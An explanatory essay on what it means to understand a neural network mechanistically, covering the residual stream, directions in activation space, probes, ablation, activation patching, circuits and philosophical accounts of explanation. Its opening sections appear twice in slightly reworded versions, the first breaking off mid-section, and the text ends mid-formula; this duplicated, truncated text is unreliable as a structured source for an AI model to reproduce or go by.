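# What it means to understand a neural network mechanistically: directions in activation space and the causal structure of a task

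## Activations, directions and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network gets from an input to an output. Developers design the training process that sets the numbers inside the network, but nobody writes the computation itself. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers don't need to understand what those numbers end up doing, and in almost all cases don't. So a person can run a network on thousands of inputs and learn to predict its answers very well without knowing the steps that produce them.

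Causal abstraction is a fairly precise proposal for what more that person would need. Roughly, it requires an algorithm whose steps pair up with parts of the network, such that changing a part has the same effect as changing the matching step. The parts are often directions in the network's activation space. To judge a claim that a network matches an algorithm in this way, a reader needs to know what a direction is, how researchers change one, and why changing it gives stronger evidence than reading it.

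### Layers and the residual stream

A neural network computes in stages called layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. Each entry in the list is a neuron, and its value on a particular input is its activation. To compute a neuron in the next layer, the network multiplies each activation by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and usually passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. With this function, if a layer has two neurons with activations 3 and 1, a neuron in the next layer with weights 2 and −4 gets 6 − 4 = 2, and a neuron with weights 1 and −4 gets −1, which becomes 0. The weights are fixed after training, while the activations depend on the input.

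A list of two numbers is a point on a plane, and a list of a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, where the geometry works the same way. Activation space is the space of all the lists of numbers that one layer can hold.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, called the embedding. From then on it keeps one running vector for each token position, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. At the end, the network converts the residual stream into a score for every token that could come next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) puts the size of the residual stream at hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands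 in large ones.

Two kinds of layer take turns adding to the stream:

- An attention layer contains several attention heads that run side by side. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give to that position and to each earlier one, mixes information from their vectors in those proportions, and adds the result at the current position. This is how information gets from one word to another. Which positions a head draws on and what it copies from them are separate matters, fixed by separate sets of weights.
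- An MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position alone. It expands the vector into a longer list, typically four times as long, applies the nonlinear function to every entry, and shrinks the list back to the original size before adding it in.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the whole thing as one equation. If h₍ₗ₋₁₎ is the stream before layer l, and h′ is the stream once the attention heads have added their part, then

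hₗ = h₍ₗ₋₁₎ + Attention(h₍ₗ₋₁₎) + MLP(h′).

The stream at any depth is therefore the embedding plus everything that the heads and MLP layers have added so far. (The equation leaves out a step that rescales the vector.) This sum makes the network easier to analyze because each component's contribution is a separate term. A contribution stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

Elhage and colleagues note that if one rotated the residual stream, and rotated every weight matrix that touches it to match, the network would behave exactly as before. A single entry of the stream is therefore no more natural a unit than a mixture of several entries. Inside an MLP layer, however, a rotation would change the result, because the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately. Some writers use the word "neuron" only for entries inside MLP layers. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024),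 in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, apply it to any entry of any activation vector, and that wider usage is simpler here.

### Reading and replacing a direction

A direction is a weighted combination of a layer's neurons, treated as a single quantity. Take the layer with two neurons again, with activation (3, 1), and the direction (0.6, 0.8). To read the direction, multiply and add:

0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6.

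That number is the activation's coordinate on the direction. A neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0. The direction (1, 0) gives 3, the first neuron's value, and (0, 1) gives 1, the second neuron's value. The squares of the weights 0.6 and 0.8 add up to 1, so the direction has length 1 and the coordinate measures distance along it.

Replacing the coordinate takes one more step. Suppose a researcher wants it to be 5 instead of 2.6. The gap is 2.4, so she moves the activation by 2.4 along the direction:

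(3, 1) + 2.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.44, 2.92).

Both neurons' values have changed, but the activation has moved only along (0.6, 0.8). Its coordinate along the perpendicular direction, (−0.8, 0.6), was −0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = −1.8 before the change and is −0.8 × 4.44 + 0.6 × 2.92 = −1.8 after it. In general, setting the coordinate of an activation h along a direction u of length 1 to a target value c gives the new activation h + (c − u·h)u, where u·h is the old coordinate. Everything perpendicular to u stays the same.

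Some quantities may need more than one number to represent them. A subspace is the set of points reached by combining several directions. One direction gives a line, two give a plane, and three give a three-dimensional space. A group of neurons is a special case of a subspace, just as a single neuron is a special case of a direction. Researchers read and replace a subspace as they do a direction, using one coordinate per dimension and leaving the perpendicular part unchanged.

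Neurons are easier to find than other directions. The network's description lists its neurons, so a researcher can examine them one at a time. Mueller and colleagues stress that the weights 0.6 and 0.8 appear nowhere in the network. A researcher has to find them among infinitely many candidates. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks store the quantities they compute with along directions, and whether they do is an open question.

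### Information that is present but unused

One way to look for a direction is to train a probe, as *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes. A researcher runs a trained network on many inputs, records the activations at some layer, and labels each input with a property of interest, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. The researcher then trains a second, small model (the probe) to predict the label from the activations alone, leaving the original network unchanged. If the probe is linear, it has one weight per neuron for each label it scores, so training it amounts to looking for directions whose coordinates track the property.

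*What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that probes have recovered from the residual stream the grammatical structure of sentences, factual associations, and even the correct answer when the model hallucinated. The last result is reason for a little suspicion, because it is unclear why the model would give the wrong answer if the right one was present.

The two-neuron layer shows how this can happen. Suppose the rest of the network uses only the layer's coordinate on (−0.8, 0.6), while the coordinate on (0.6, 0.8) tracks some property of the input perfectly. A probe will read off that property without error. But changing the coordinate on (0.6, 0.8) from 2.6 to 5, or even to 500, leaves the other coordinate at −1.8, so the network's output can't change.

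In real networks, too, probes can predict properties that contribute little to the network's task. Belinkov reviews an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained networks on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the activations. Elazar and colleagues tested what happens when a property is removed. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, projected the directions it relied on out of the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. Then they checked how well the language model still predicted words. Removing properties that probes had predicted with high accuracy did not necessarily hurt the model's performance much.

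Some probes do detect information that the model uses. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number (singular or plural) to adjust a language model's activations. This barely changed the model's general performance, but it improved the model's results on sentences designed to test whether verbs agree with their subjects. A probe's accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

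Another problem is that the probe itself learns. Hewitt and Liang, also cited in Belinkov's review, trained probes on randomised labels that they could only predict by memorising. Nonlinear probes tended to do nearly as well on these as on the real labels, which suggests that their accuracy on the real labels came partly from memorisation. Linear probes showed a larger gap between the two. This is one reason to prefer linear probes, but it doesn't show that the network uses the information they detect.

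### Ablation and interchange

To find out whether the network uses a quantity, researchers change it and watch the output. An intervention forces a part of the network to a chosen value and lets everything downstream run as usual. The part can be a neuron, a direction, a subspace, an attention head or a whole layer. Mueller and colleagues measure the effect by taking some score of the output on an ordinary run, such as the probability of the correct next word, and subtracting the same score on the run with the forced value. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the effect is 0.6.

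It then matters which value the researcher forces. In an ablation, that value is meant to wipe out the information, and is usually zero or the average over many inputs. Zero-ablating the direction (0.6, 0.8) turns (3, 1) into (1.44, −1.08). Elazar and colleagues ablated many directions in their language model, one after another. A large drop in performance shows that the ablated part matters for the task, but not what it contributes. A small drop is also hard to interpret because, as Mueller and colleagues report, other attention heads sometimes make up for an ablated one.

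An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, replaces the value of some part of the network with the value that part takes on a second input. The input being run is the base, and the second input is the source. Suppose the base is "The capital of France is" and the source is "The capital of Italy is". The researcher runs the source, records the part's value, then runs the base with that value substituted. If the answer switches from Paris to Rome, the part carries information that determines which country the network answers about. If the answer stays at Paris, either the part does not carry that information or the rest of the network gets it elsewhere.

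Even with the same two inputs, the result of an interchange depends on which part of the activation we replace. Suppose the base activation is (3, 1) and the source activation is (1, 5.5). Interchanging the whole layer gives (1, 5.5), and interchanging only the first neuron gives (1, 1). The source's coordinate along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 + 4.4 = 5, so interchanging that coordinate gives (4.44, 2.92). The output may flip in one of these experiments and not in the others.

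I think of the advantage over ablation as mostly one of precision.

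## Activations, directions and interventions

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network gets from an input to an output. Developers design the training process that sets the numbers inside the network, but nobody writes down the computation those numbers carry out. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers don't need to understand what the numbers do, and in almost all cases don't. So a person can run a network on thousands of inputs, learn to predict its answers very well, and still have no idea what steps lead to them.

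Causal abstraction is a fairly precise proposal for what more that person would need. Roughly, it requires an algorithm whose steps pair up with parts of the network, such that changing a part has the same effect as changing the matching step. These parts are often directions in the network's activation space. To judge such a claim, one has to know what a direction is, how a researcher changes one, and why changing it gives stronger evidence than reading it.

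### Layers and the residual stream

A neural network computes in stages called layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. Each entry in the list is a neuron, and its value on a particular input is its activation. To compute the activation of a neuron in the next layer, the network multiplies each activation in the current layer by a number called a weight, adds up the products, and usually passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if a layer has two neurons with activations 3 and 1, a neuron in the next layer with weights 2 and −4 gets 6 − 4 = 2, and a neuron with weights 1 and −4 gets 3 − 4 = −1, which becomes 0. The weights are fixed after training, while the activations depend on the input.

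A list of two numbers is a point on a plane, and a list of a thousand numbers is likewise a point in a thousand-dimensional space, where the geometry works the same way. Activation space is the space of all possible lists of numbers that one layer can hold.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called the embedding. It then keeps one running vector for each token position, called the residual stream. Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the network converts the running vector into a score for every token that could come next. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda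 and colleagues, 2021).

Two kinds of layer take turns adding to the stream:

- An attention layer contains several attention heads that run side by side. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give to that position and to each earlier one, mixes information from their vectors in those proportions, and adds the result at the current position. This is how information gets from one word to another.
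- An MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position alone. It expands the vector into a longer list, typically four times as long, applies the nonlinear function to every entry, and shrinks the list back to the original size before adding it in.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the whole thing as one equation. If h(l−1) is the stream before layer l, and h′ is the stream once the attention heads have added their part, then

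h(l) = h(l−1) + Attention(h(l−1)) + MLP(h′).

If we apply this equation at every layer, the stream at any depth is the embedding plus everything the heads and MLP layers have added so far. (The equation omits a step that rescales the vector.) This sum makes the network easier to analyze because each component's contribution is a separate term. A contribution stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

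Elhage and colleagues note that if one rotated the residual stream, and rotated every weight matrix that touches it to match, the network would behave exactly as before. A single entry of the stream, such as the third, is therefore no more natural a unit than a mixture of the third and the ninetieth. But inside an MLP layer, the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, so a rotation there would change the result. Some writers use the word "neuron" only for entries inside MLP layers. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, apply it to any entry of any activation vector, which is simpler.

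### Reading and replacing a direction

A direction is a weighted combination of a layer's neurons that one treats as a single quantity. Take the layer with two neurons again, with activation (3, 1), and the direction (0.6, 0.8). To read the direction, multiply and add:

0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6.

That number is the activation's coordinate on the direction. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. The direction (1, 0) gives 3, the first neuron's value, and (0, 1) gives 1, the second's. The weights 0.6 and 0.8 were chosen because their squares add up to 1, so the direction has length 1 and the coordinate measures distance along it.

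Replacing the coordinate takes one more step. Suppose a researcher wants it to be 5 instead of 2.6. The gap is 2.4, so she moves the activation by 2.4 along the direction:

(3, 1) + 2.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.44, 2.92).

The intervention changed the values of both neurons, from (3, 1) to (4.44, 2.92), but it moved the activation only along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The coordinate along the perpendicular direction, (−0.8, 0.6), is the same before and after: −0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = −1.8 and −0.8 × 4.44 + 0.6 × 2.92 = −1.8. In general, setting the coordinate of an activation h along a direction u of length 1 to a target value c gives the new activation h + (c − u·h)u, where u·h is the old coordinate. The part of h perpendicular to u does not change.

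Some quantities may take more than one number to represent. A subspace is the set of points reachable by combining several directions. One direction gives a line, and two give a plane. A group of neurons is a special case of a subspace, just as a single neuron is a special case of a direction. Researchers read and replace an activation's coordinates in a subspace, one for each dimension, as they do for a single direction, and leave the perpendicular part unchanged.

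A network has a finite number of neurons, so a researcher can examine them one at a time. But the weights 0.6 and 0.8, as Mueller and colleagues stress, are not part of the network's own computation. A researcher has to find them among infinitely many candidates. It is a separate question whether networks store the quantities they compute with along directions. The claim that they do is called the linear representation hypothesis.

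### Information that is present but unused

One way to look for a direction is to train a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure. A researcher runs a trained network on many inputs, records the activations at some layer, and labels each input with a property of interest, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. The researcher then trains a second, small model (the probe) to predict the label from the activations alone. The original network does not change. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property has one weight per neuron, so training it amounts to looking for a direction whose coordinate tracks the property.

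According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), probes have recovered factual associations and the grammatical structure of sentences from models' internal activations, and even the correct answer in cases where the model's output was a hallucination. The last result is a little suspicious, because it is unclear why the model would give a wrong answer if the right one was in its activations.

The two-neuron layer shows how a probe can find information that the rest of the network doesn't use. Suppose the coordinate on (0.6, 0.8) tracks some property of the input perfectly, and the rest of the network takes only the coordinate on (−0.8, 0.6) from the layer. A probe will read the property without error. But changing the coordinate on (0.6, 0.8) from 2.6 to 5, or even to 500, can't change the output, because the rest of the network still receives −1.8.

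Real networks show something similar. Belinkov reviews an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who built training data in which a property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the resulting network's activations. Elazar and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict a property such as part of speech from a language model's activations, removed the directions the probe relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process. They then measured how well the model still predicted words. Removing a property that probes had predicted with high accuracy did not necessarily make the model's word predictions much worse.

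A probe can also find information that the model uses. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number (singular or plural) to adjust a language model's activations. This barely changed the model's general performance, but it improved performance on sentences designed to test whether verbs agree with their subjects. So a probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

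Another problem is that the probe itself learns. Hewitt and Liang, whose work Belinkov also reviews, trained probes on random labels that the probes could only get right by memorising. Nonlinear probes tended to score only slightly better on real labels than on random ones, which suggests that memorising accounted for part of their accuracy. The gap tended to be larger for linear probes, which is one reason to prefer them, but it doesn't show that the network uses the information they extract.

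### Ablation and interchange

Researchers test whether the network uses a quantity by changing it and observing the output. An intervention forces part of the network to a chosen value and lets everything downstream run as usual. The part can be a neuron, a direction, a subspace, an attention head or a whole layer. Mueller and colleagues measure the effect by scoring the output on an ordinary run, for example by the probability of the correct next word, and subtracting the same score on the run with the forced value. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the effect is 0.6.

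The researcher still has to decide which value to force. An ablation uses a value meant to remove the information, usually zero or the average over many inputs. For example, setting the coordinate on (0.6, 0.8) to zero turns (3, 1) into (1.44, −1.08). Elazar and colleagues ablated many directions in their language model, one after another. A large drop in performance shows that the ablated part matters for the task, but not what it contributes. A small drop is also hard to interpret because, as Mueller and colleagues report, other attention heads sometimes compensate for an ablated one.

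In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, the researcher records the value of some part of the network on one input, the source, then runs the network on another input, the base, with that value substituted in. Suppose the source is "The capital of Italy is" and the base is "The capital of France is". If the substitution switches the answer from Paris to Rome, the part carries information that determines which country's capital the network names. If the answer stays at Paris, either the part does not carry that information or the rest of the network also gets it from somewhere else. Patching allows a much sharper prediction than ablation does, since it specifies a particular new answer rather than just a worse one. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, credit the first use of the technique on neural networks to two 2020 papers, one by Vig and colleagues and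 one by Geiger and colleagues.

The result of an interchange depends on which part of the activation is interchanged, even when the two inputs stay the same. Suppose the base activation is (3, 1) and the source activation is (1, 5.5). Interchanging the whole layer gives (1, 5.5), and interchanging only the first neuron gives (1, 1). The source's coordinate along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 + 4.4 = 5, so interchanging only that coordinate gives (4.44, 2.92). The output may flip in one of these three experiments and not in the others.

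Most behaviours involve several components working together. A circuit is the subset of a network's components, and the connections between them, that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. In one well-known example, induction heads help a transformer continue a repeating pattern such as A B A B A with another B. An attention head in an early layer adds information about the previous token to each position. A head in a later layer then gives most weight to positions that follow an A. Those positions contain B, so the head raises the score of B. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers, which is consistent with one head using information that another has added. Barez and colleagues explain that, in one line of circuit research, a proposed circuit is considered successful if it recovers the full model's performance on inputs that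 exercise the behaviour.

### The word "mechanistic"

Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for a series of posts on image networks that began in 2020. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he wanted to distinguish the work from saliency methods, which mark the pixels that most affect an output. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah compares the researcher to a programmer who has only a program's compiled code and wants to recover how it works. The weights correspond to the compiled code, the activations to the computer's memory while the program runs, and a neuron or direction to a variable. The programmer has to work out how to divide the memory into variables before they can understand the instructions.

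The word "mechanistic" has since taken on several meanings. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish a narrow technical sense, which requires claims about causes inside the network, from a broad technical sense, which covers any description of a model's internals, including those obtained with probes. They also identify two cultural senses, one covering work by a community that formed around concern over AI safety and a looser one covering all interpretability research on AI. Barez and colleagues use something close to the narrow technical sense and ask for interventions. A few researchers go further and ask for a complete causal path from input to output. By that standard, induction heads are only part of an explanation, because an account of them leaves out how the network recognises A B A B A as a repeating pattern.

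## What an account must do to count as understanding

Suppose someone runs a network on a million questions and stores its answers in a lookup table. The table perfectly predicts the network's answers to those questions, but it doesn't explain them, because it has no steps between question and answer. A second network trained to imitate the first will probably do better on questions outside the table, but how it produces its answers would also need to be explained.

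### The same answers by different steps

Two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still compute it differently. For example, two networks might both add three numbers, a, b and c, but one computes a + b and then adds c, while the other computes b + c and then adds a. An interchange intervention can tell them apart by running each network on a base input and replacing its intermediate value with the one it computes on a source input. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 0, 1), both networks answer 6 on the base without the intervention. In the network that stores a + b, the source value is 4, so the intervention changes the answer to 4 + 3 = 7. In the network that stores b + c, the source value is 1, so the answer becomes 1 + 1 = 2.

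Real networks can differ in this way too. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. One came from Picbreeder, a website where users evolved pictures, each drawn by its own small network. The other learned the picture by stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. Each neuron's activations over all the pixels also form a picture, which the researchers could inspect. The evolved network came close to having one separate part for each regularity in the skull. The trained network split single concepts into disconnected pieces and mixed unrelated ones together. When the researchers swept weights through a range of values, networks like the evolved one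 were much better at varying a single underlying concept of the picture.

These changes were to weights rather than activations, and Kumar and colleagues call the domain a toy one. A follow-up, *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), concedes that such differences remain hard to study. Still, in this case someone could know every output of a network and be badly wrong about what happens when a value inside it changes.

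### Woodward and the mechanists

James Woodward's account of explanation is probably the philosophical account closest to an interchange experiment. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), he argues that to explain an outcome is to show how it would have differed if its causes had been different. In a standard example, the height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow because, with the sun at a given angle, a taller pole would cast a longer shadow. The shadow's length predicts the pole's height equally well but doesn't explain it, because moving the light to lengthen the shadow leaves the pole unchanged. Similarly, a probe that reads a direction the network never uses can make accurate predictions without explaining what the network does.

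Woodward's account distinguishes causes from mere correlates, and it lets explanations come in degrees, since one can answer more what-if questions than another. For neural networks, these questions are easy to answer, because anyone with the weights can set any neuron to any value and run the rest of the network to see what happens. Access to those answers can't be enough for understanding, or anyone who downloaded a network would understand it. Woodward also requires a generalisation that stays true across a range of changes. That helps, but it doesn't settle which variables the generalisation should mention, and a network offers infinitely many candidates.

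Mechanist philosophers ask for something more concrete. In "Thinking about Mechanisms" (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver describe a mechanism as entities and activities whose organisation regularly produces a certain change from start to finish. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen give a similar account in terms of parts, operations and organisation. An explanation of how the heart pumps blood would describe the chambers, valves and muscle, what each does, and in what order.

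The main argument of *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) is that a true generalisation can leave a process unexplained. The paper uses the example of a metal rod that expands when someone heats it. The law that metals expand when heated applies to the rod but doesn't describe how the expansion happens. An explanation that does is that the atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average spacing between them and so lengthens the rod.

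A mechanist needs a system that can be divided into parts with separate functions. Sharkey and colleagues report that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, and that some of what a language model represents may span several layers. A mechanist can reply that the real parts are directions or subspaces, but someone must then show that these are parts of the network's computation and not just a convenient way for the researcher to divide it.

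### Marr's levels and the microprocessor

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can understand a machine that processes information. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs and what steps lead from one to the other. The implementation level covers what physical process carries out those steps.

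Modular addition, for example, is the arithmetic of clocks, where 9 + 5 = 2 because the count starts again after 12. That description belongs to the computational level. A person might add the numbers with ordinary carrying and then subtract 12. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned to do it with a Fourier transform, which represents numbers using waves. Researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect. The person and the transformer match at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. At the implementation level, the transformer multiplies matrices on a computer chip, which is already well understood.

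A claim to understand a network's reasoning is mostly a claim about what Marr called the algorithmic level. One objection to using his scheme is that a trained network may have no tidy algorithm. An engineer designing a calculator starts with an algorithm and builds a device to carry it out, but training only rewards good outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks may have memorised answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

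Even where a tidy algorithm exists, standard methods can miss it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a system that engineers already understood at every level, the MOS 6502 chip. The chip was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Enthusiasts had worked out the connections among its 3,510 transistors from microscope photographs, accurately enough for a simulated chip to run video games. The researchers treated three of these games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the equivalent of an animal's behaviours.

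They also knew what a good answer would look like, and none of the methods recovered it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. The decoded instruction switches on the relevant parts, such as the registers, which hold numbers, and the arithmetic unit, which adds them. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which consist of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

| Method | What Jonas and Kording found | What they already knew about the chip |
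|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several apparent types of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,565 removals had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, and others stopped only some games | No transistor is specific to a game; transistors carry out simple functions such as addition |
| Comparing a transistor's switching with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors tracked brightness strongly | The five they displayed have no direct connection to the pixel's brightness |
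| Averaging the activity in each region | Rhythms that resemble brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Using one region's past activity to predict another's future activity | Some correct links, such as registers affecting the accumulator (which holds results) | In one game the method missed the accumulator's effect on the registers |
| Reducing all the activity to six underlying signals | Signals that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | This says little about how the chip processes information |

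Removing a transistor is an intervention that establishes a causal fact, but that fact is nearly useless for understanding the chip. A researcher who found that one transistor mattered only for Donkey Kong might conclude that it is specific to that game, when it actually belongs to a general-purpose circuit that the game happens to need. Part of the problem is that a whole game is too coarse a behaviour. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation.

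Jonas and Kording also remark that testing the right structure would be reasonably easy if one had a way to hypothesise it. This is encouraging for causal abstraction, where the researcher starts with a hypothesised algorithm and looks for parts that behave like its variables. They did not try, for instance, replacing a register's contents with the number it holds during a different instruction. The study was also limited to simulating the start-up of each game. Jonas and Kording describe it as a test of the naive use of these methods, and they warn against generalising too freely from a processor to a brain.

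### Lillicrap and Kording's case for the learning rule

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students can understand those lines. After training, the network has millions of weights. Anyone can inspect all of them, but nobody feels that they grasp how the network tells a cat from a dog.

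Their argument depends on the claim that, at least so far, people have only understood things that have a compact description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough for unbeatable play. Go has more than 10 to the power of 10⁴⁸ possible games, and despite centuries of instruction books, nobody knows a compact way to evaluate a position. A network that plays Go well presumably reflects that complexity. Knowledge of the world is also hard to compress, since much of it consists of peculiarities. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones, and no short principle generates all of these facts. Attempts to shrink image-recognition networks had stalled at about 100,000 parameters, and people could not make sense of even those smaller networks.

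Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying the things that have a compact description, namely the architecture, the learning rule and the training objective. These are also more useful to an engineer, who can change them to build something new.

This proposal is weak because it addresses a different question. Nearly the same training code can produce a network that labels images or one that continues text. Someone who knows the code perfectly may still not know why a particular network labeled a picture of a cat as a dog.

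The argument from compression also seems to prove less than it first appears to. A phone book is long and has no short summary, but the method for finding a number in it takes one sentence to explain. A network that stores thousands of capital cities might look them all up in the same way, and a person could then understand the method without memorising the capitals. Whether large networks work like this is an empirical question. Lillicrap and Kording allow that researchers may one day find an intermediate language for describing trained networks, good enough for people to write a powerful network directly instead of training one. Researchers have found a compact description of the trained transformer that does modular addition, though that task is very small.

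### Understanding as an ability

Sharkey and colleagues say that people understand a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling the network more precisely or designing a better one. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik expressed a similar idea in his essay about whether a biologist could fix a radio, an essay that inspired Jonas and Kording's microprocessor study. As they describe his view, someone understands a system when they can repair a broken one.

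This approach is appealing because it makes understanding testable. A researcher who claims to know the mechanism behind a model's refusals can try to predict or change them, and others can check the results.

However, the word "or" in the definition means that an account can qualify by satisfying only one of the alternatives. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to improve a language model's grammar. They had some knowledge of the internals and reached a practical goal, which seems to meet the definition, but they could have done this with little idea of how the model makes verbs agree with their subjects. People can also succeed with a false theory, as astronomers did when they predicted the positions of the planets for centuries by assuming that the planets went around the Earth.

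### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four requirements

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

- A model-level explanation concerns the network itself. It doesn't cover the surrounding software that picks words from the network's scores, connects it to tools or gets it to write out its reasoning.
- An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. If someone says that the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed a pen off the desk, the story has causes and steps but there is no aether. In a network, the worry is about directions or components that exist only in the researcher's description.
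- A causal-mechanistic explanation gives a continuous chain of causes from beginning to end. Saying that a cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms mentions real things but gives no steps. Pointing out that ice cream sales rise on days with more shark attacks gives only a correlation.
- A falsifiable explanation makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong. "The seasons change when Zeus feels like it" makes none, because it fits any weather.

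Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge an obvious limitation of the first requirement. People deal with whole AI systems, and a system that uses tools or combines several models may behave in ways that no account of a single network explains.

A more ambitious claim is that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. That explanation consists of the computations that lead from input to output, described in terms of the structures the network has learned. An account can therefore be faithful in two senses. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match what happens inside the network, layer by layer. Suppose a network adds a, b and c by computing a + b first. An account that computes b + c first is behaviourally faithful to the network but not explanatorily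 faithful, because its intermediate step is different.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is an explanation to find inside a neural network. They adapt an argument that philosophers use to defend belief in electrons and other unobservable things. Scientific theories make remarkably accurate new predictions, which would be a miracle if the theories were nowhere near true. Neural networks also predict new data remarkably well, so their internal structure probably corresponds in some way to structure in the world.

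They then apply the same argument to the researcher's own account of the network. Suppose the account predicts the activations at each layer, and these activations pass three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about some property, the network must use that information, and patching in activations from another input must be able to make the network respond as if its input had the property when it does not. It would then be a strange coincidence if the account were entirely wrong.

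This is a decent argument for taking a successful account seriously, but a weak one for thinking it is the only successful account. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) itself describes two groups of researchers who analysed the same algorithmic task and produced what looked like two valid explanations of the same model, with contradictory mechanisms. The true explanation may well be unique, but the accounts' apparent success didn't show which was closer to it.

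People might also be unable to follow the explanation even if they found it, because the network might use concepts that humans can't grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that humans can understand what matters in a network's behaviour. They say the whole field depends on this conjecture, but they don't argue for it.

### Choosing between faithful accounts

A complete record of every calculation the network performs on an input meets all four of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's requirements for a valid explanation, because it concerns the network, refers only to real things, leaves no gaps and could be checked. But it is useless as an explanation because it is as complicated as the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also list virtues that make one valid explanation better than another. They draw on several traditions in the philosophy of science and treat simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard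 to vary as the most important virtues.

One can measure an explanation's simplicity by the number of things it refers to, the number of bits needed to write it down, or the length of the shortest program that would generate it. These measures can disagree. An account that uses three directions in a thousand-dimensional layer refers to fewer things than one that uses thirty neurons, but writing down the directions takes three thousand weights rather than thirty labels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the choice of measure as an open question for interpretability.

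Fruitfulness is how well an explanation predicts data that nobody had when it was made. In their notation, an explanation E has accuracy P(x_T | E), the probability it gives to the data used to build it, and fruitfulness P(x_I | E), the probability it gives to later data. A lookup table could have perfect accuracy but very low fruitfulness.

The third virtue comes from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation is hard to vary if small changes to it make it worse. One Greek myth has winter arrive because Demeter is sad whenever her daughter visits Hades. This makes a testable prediction, that winter comes everywhere at once, and Australia refutes it. But a storyteller could swap in different gods with different quarrels and keep every prediction. The tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to replace in this way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give each explanation a score,

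hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E),

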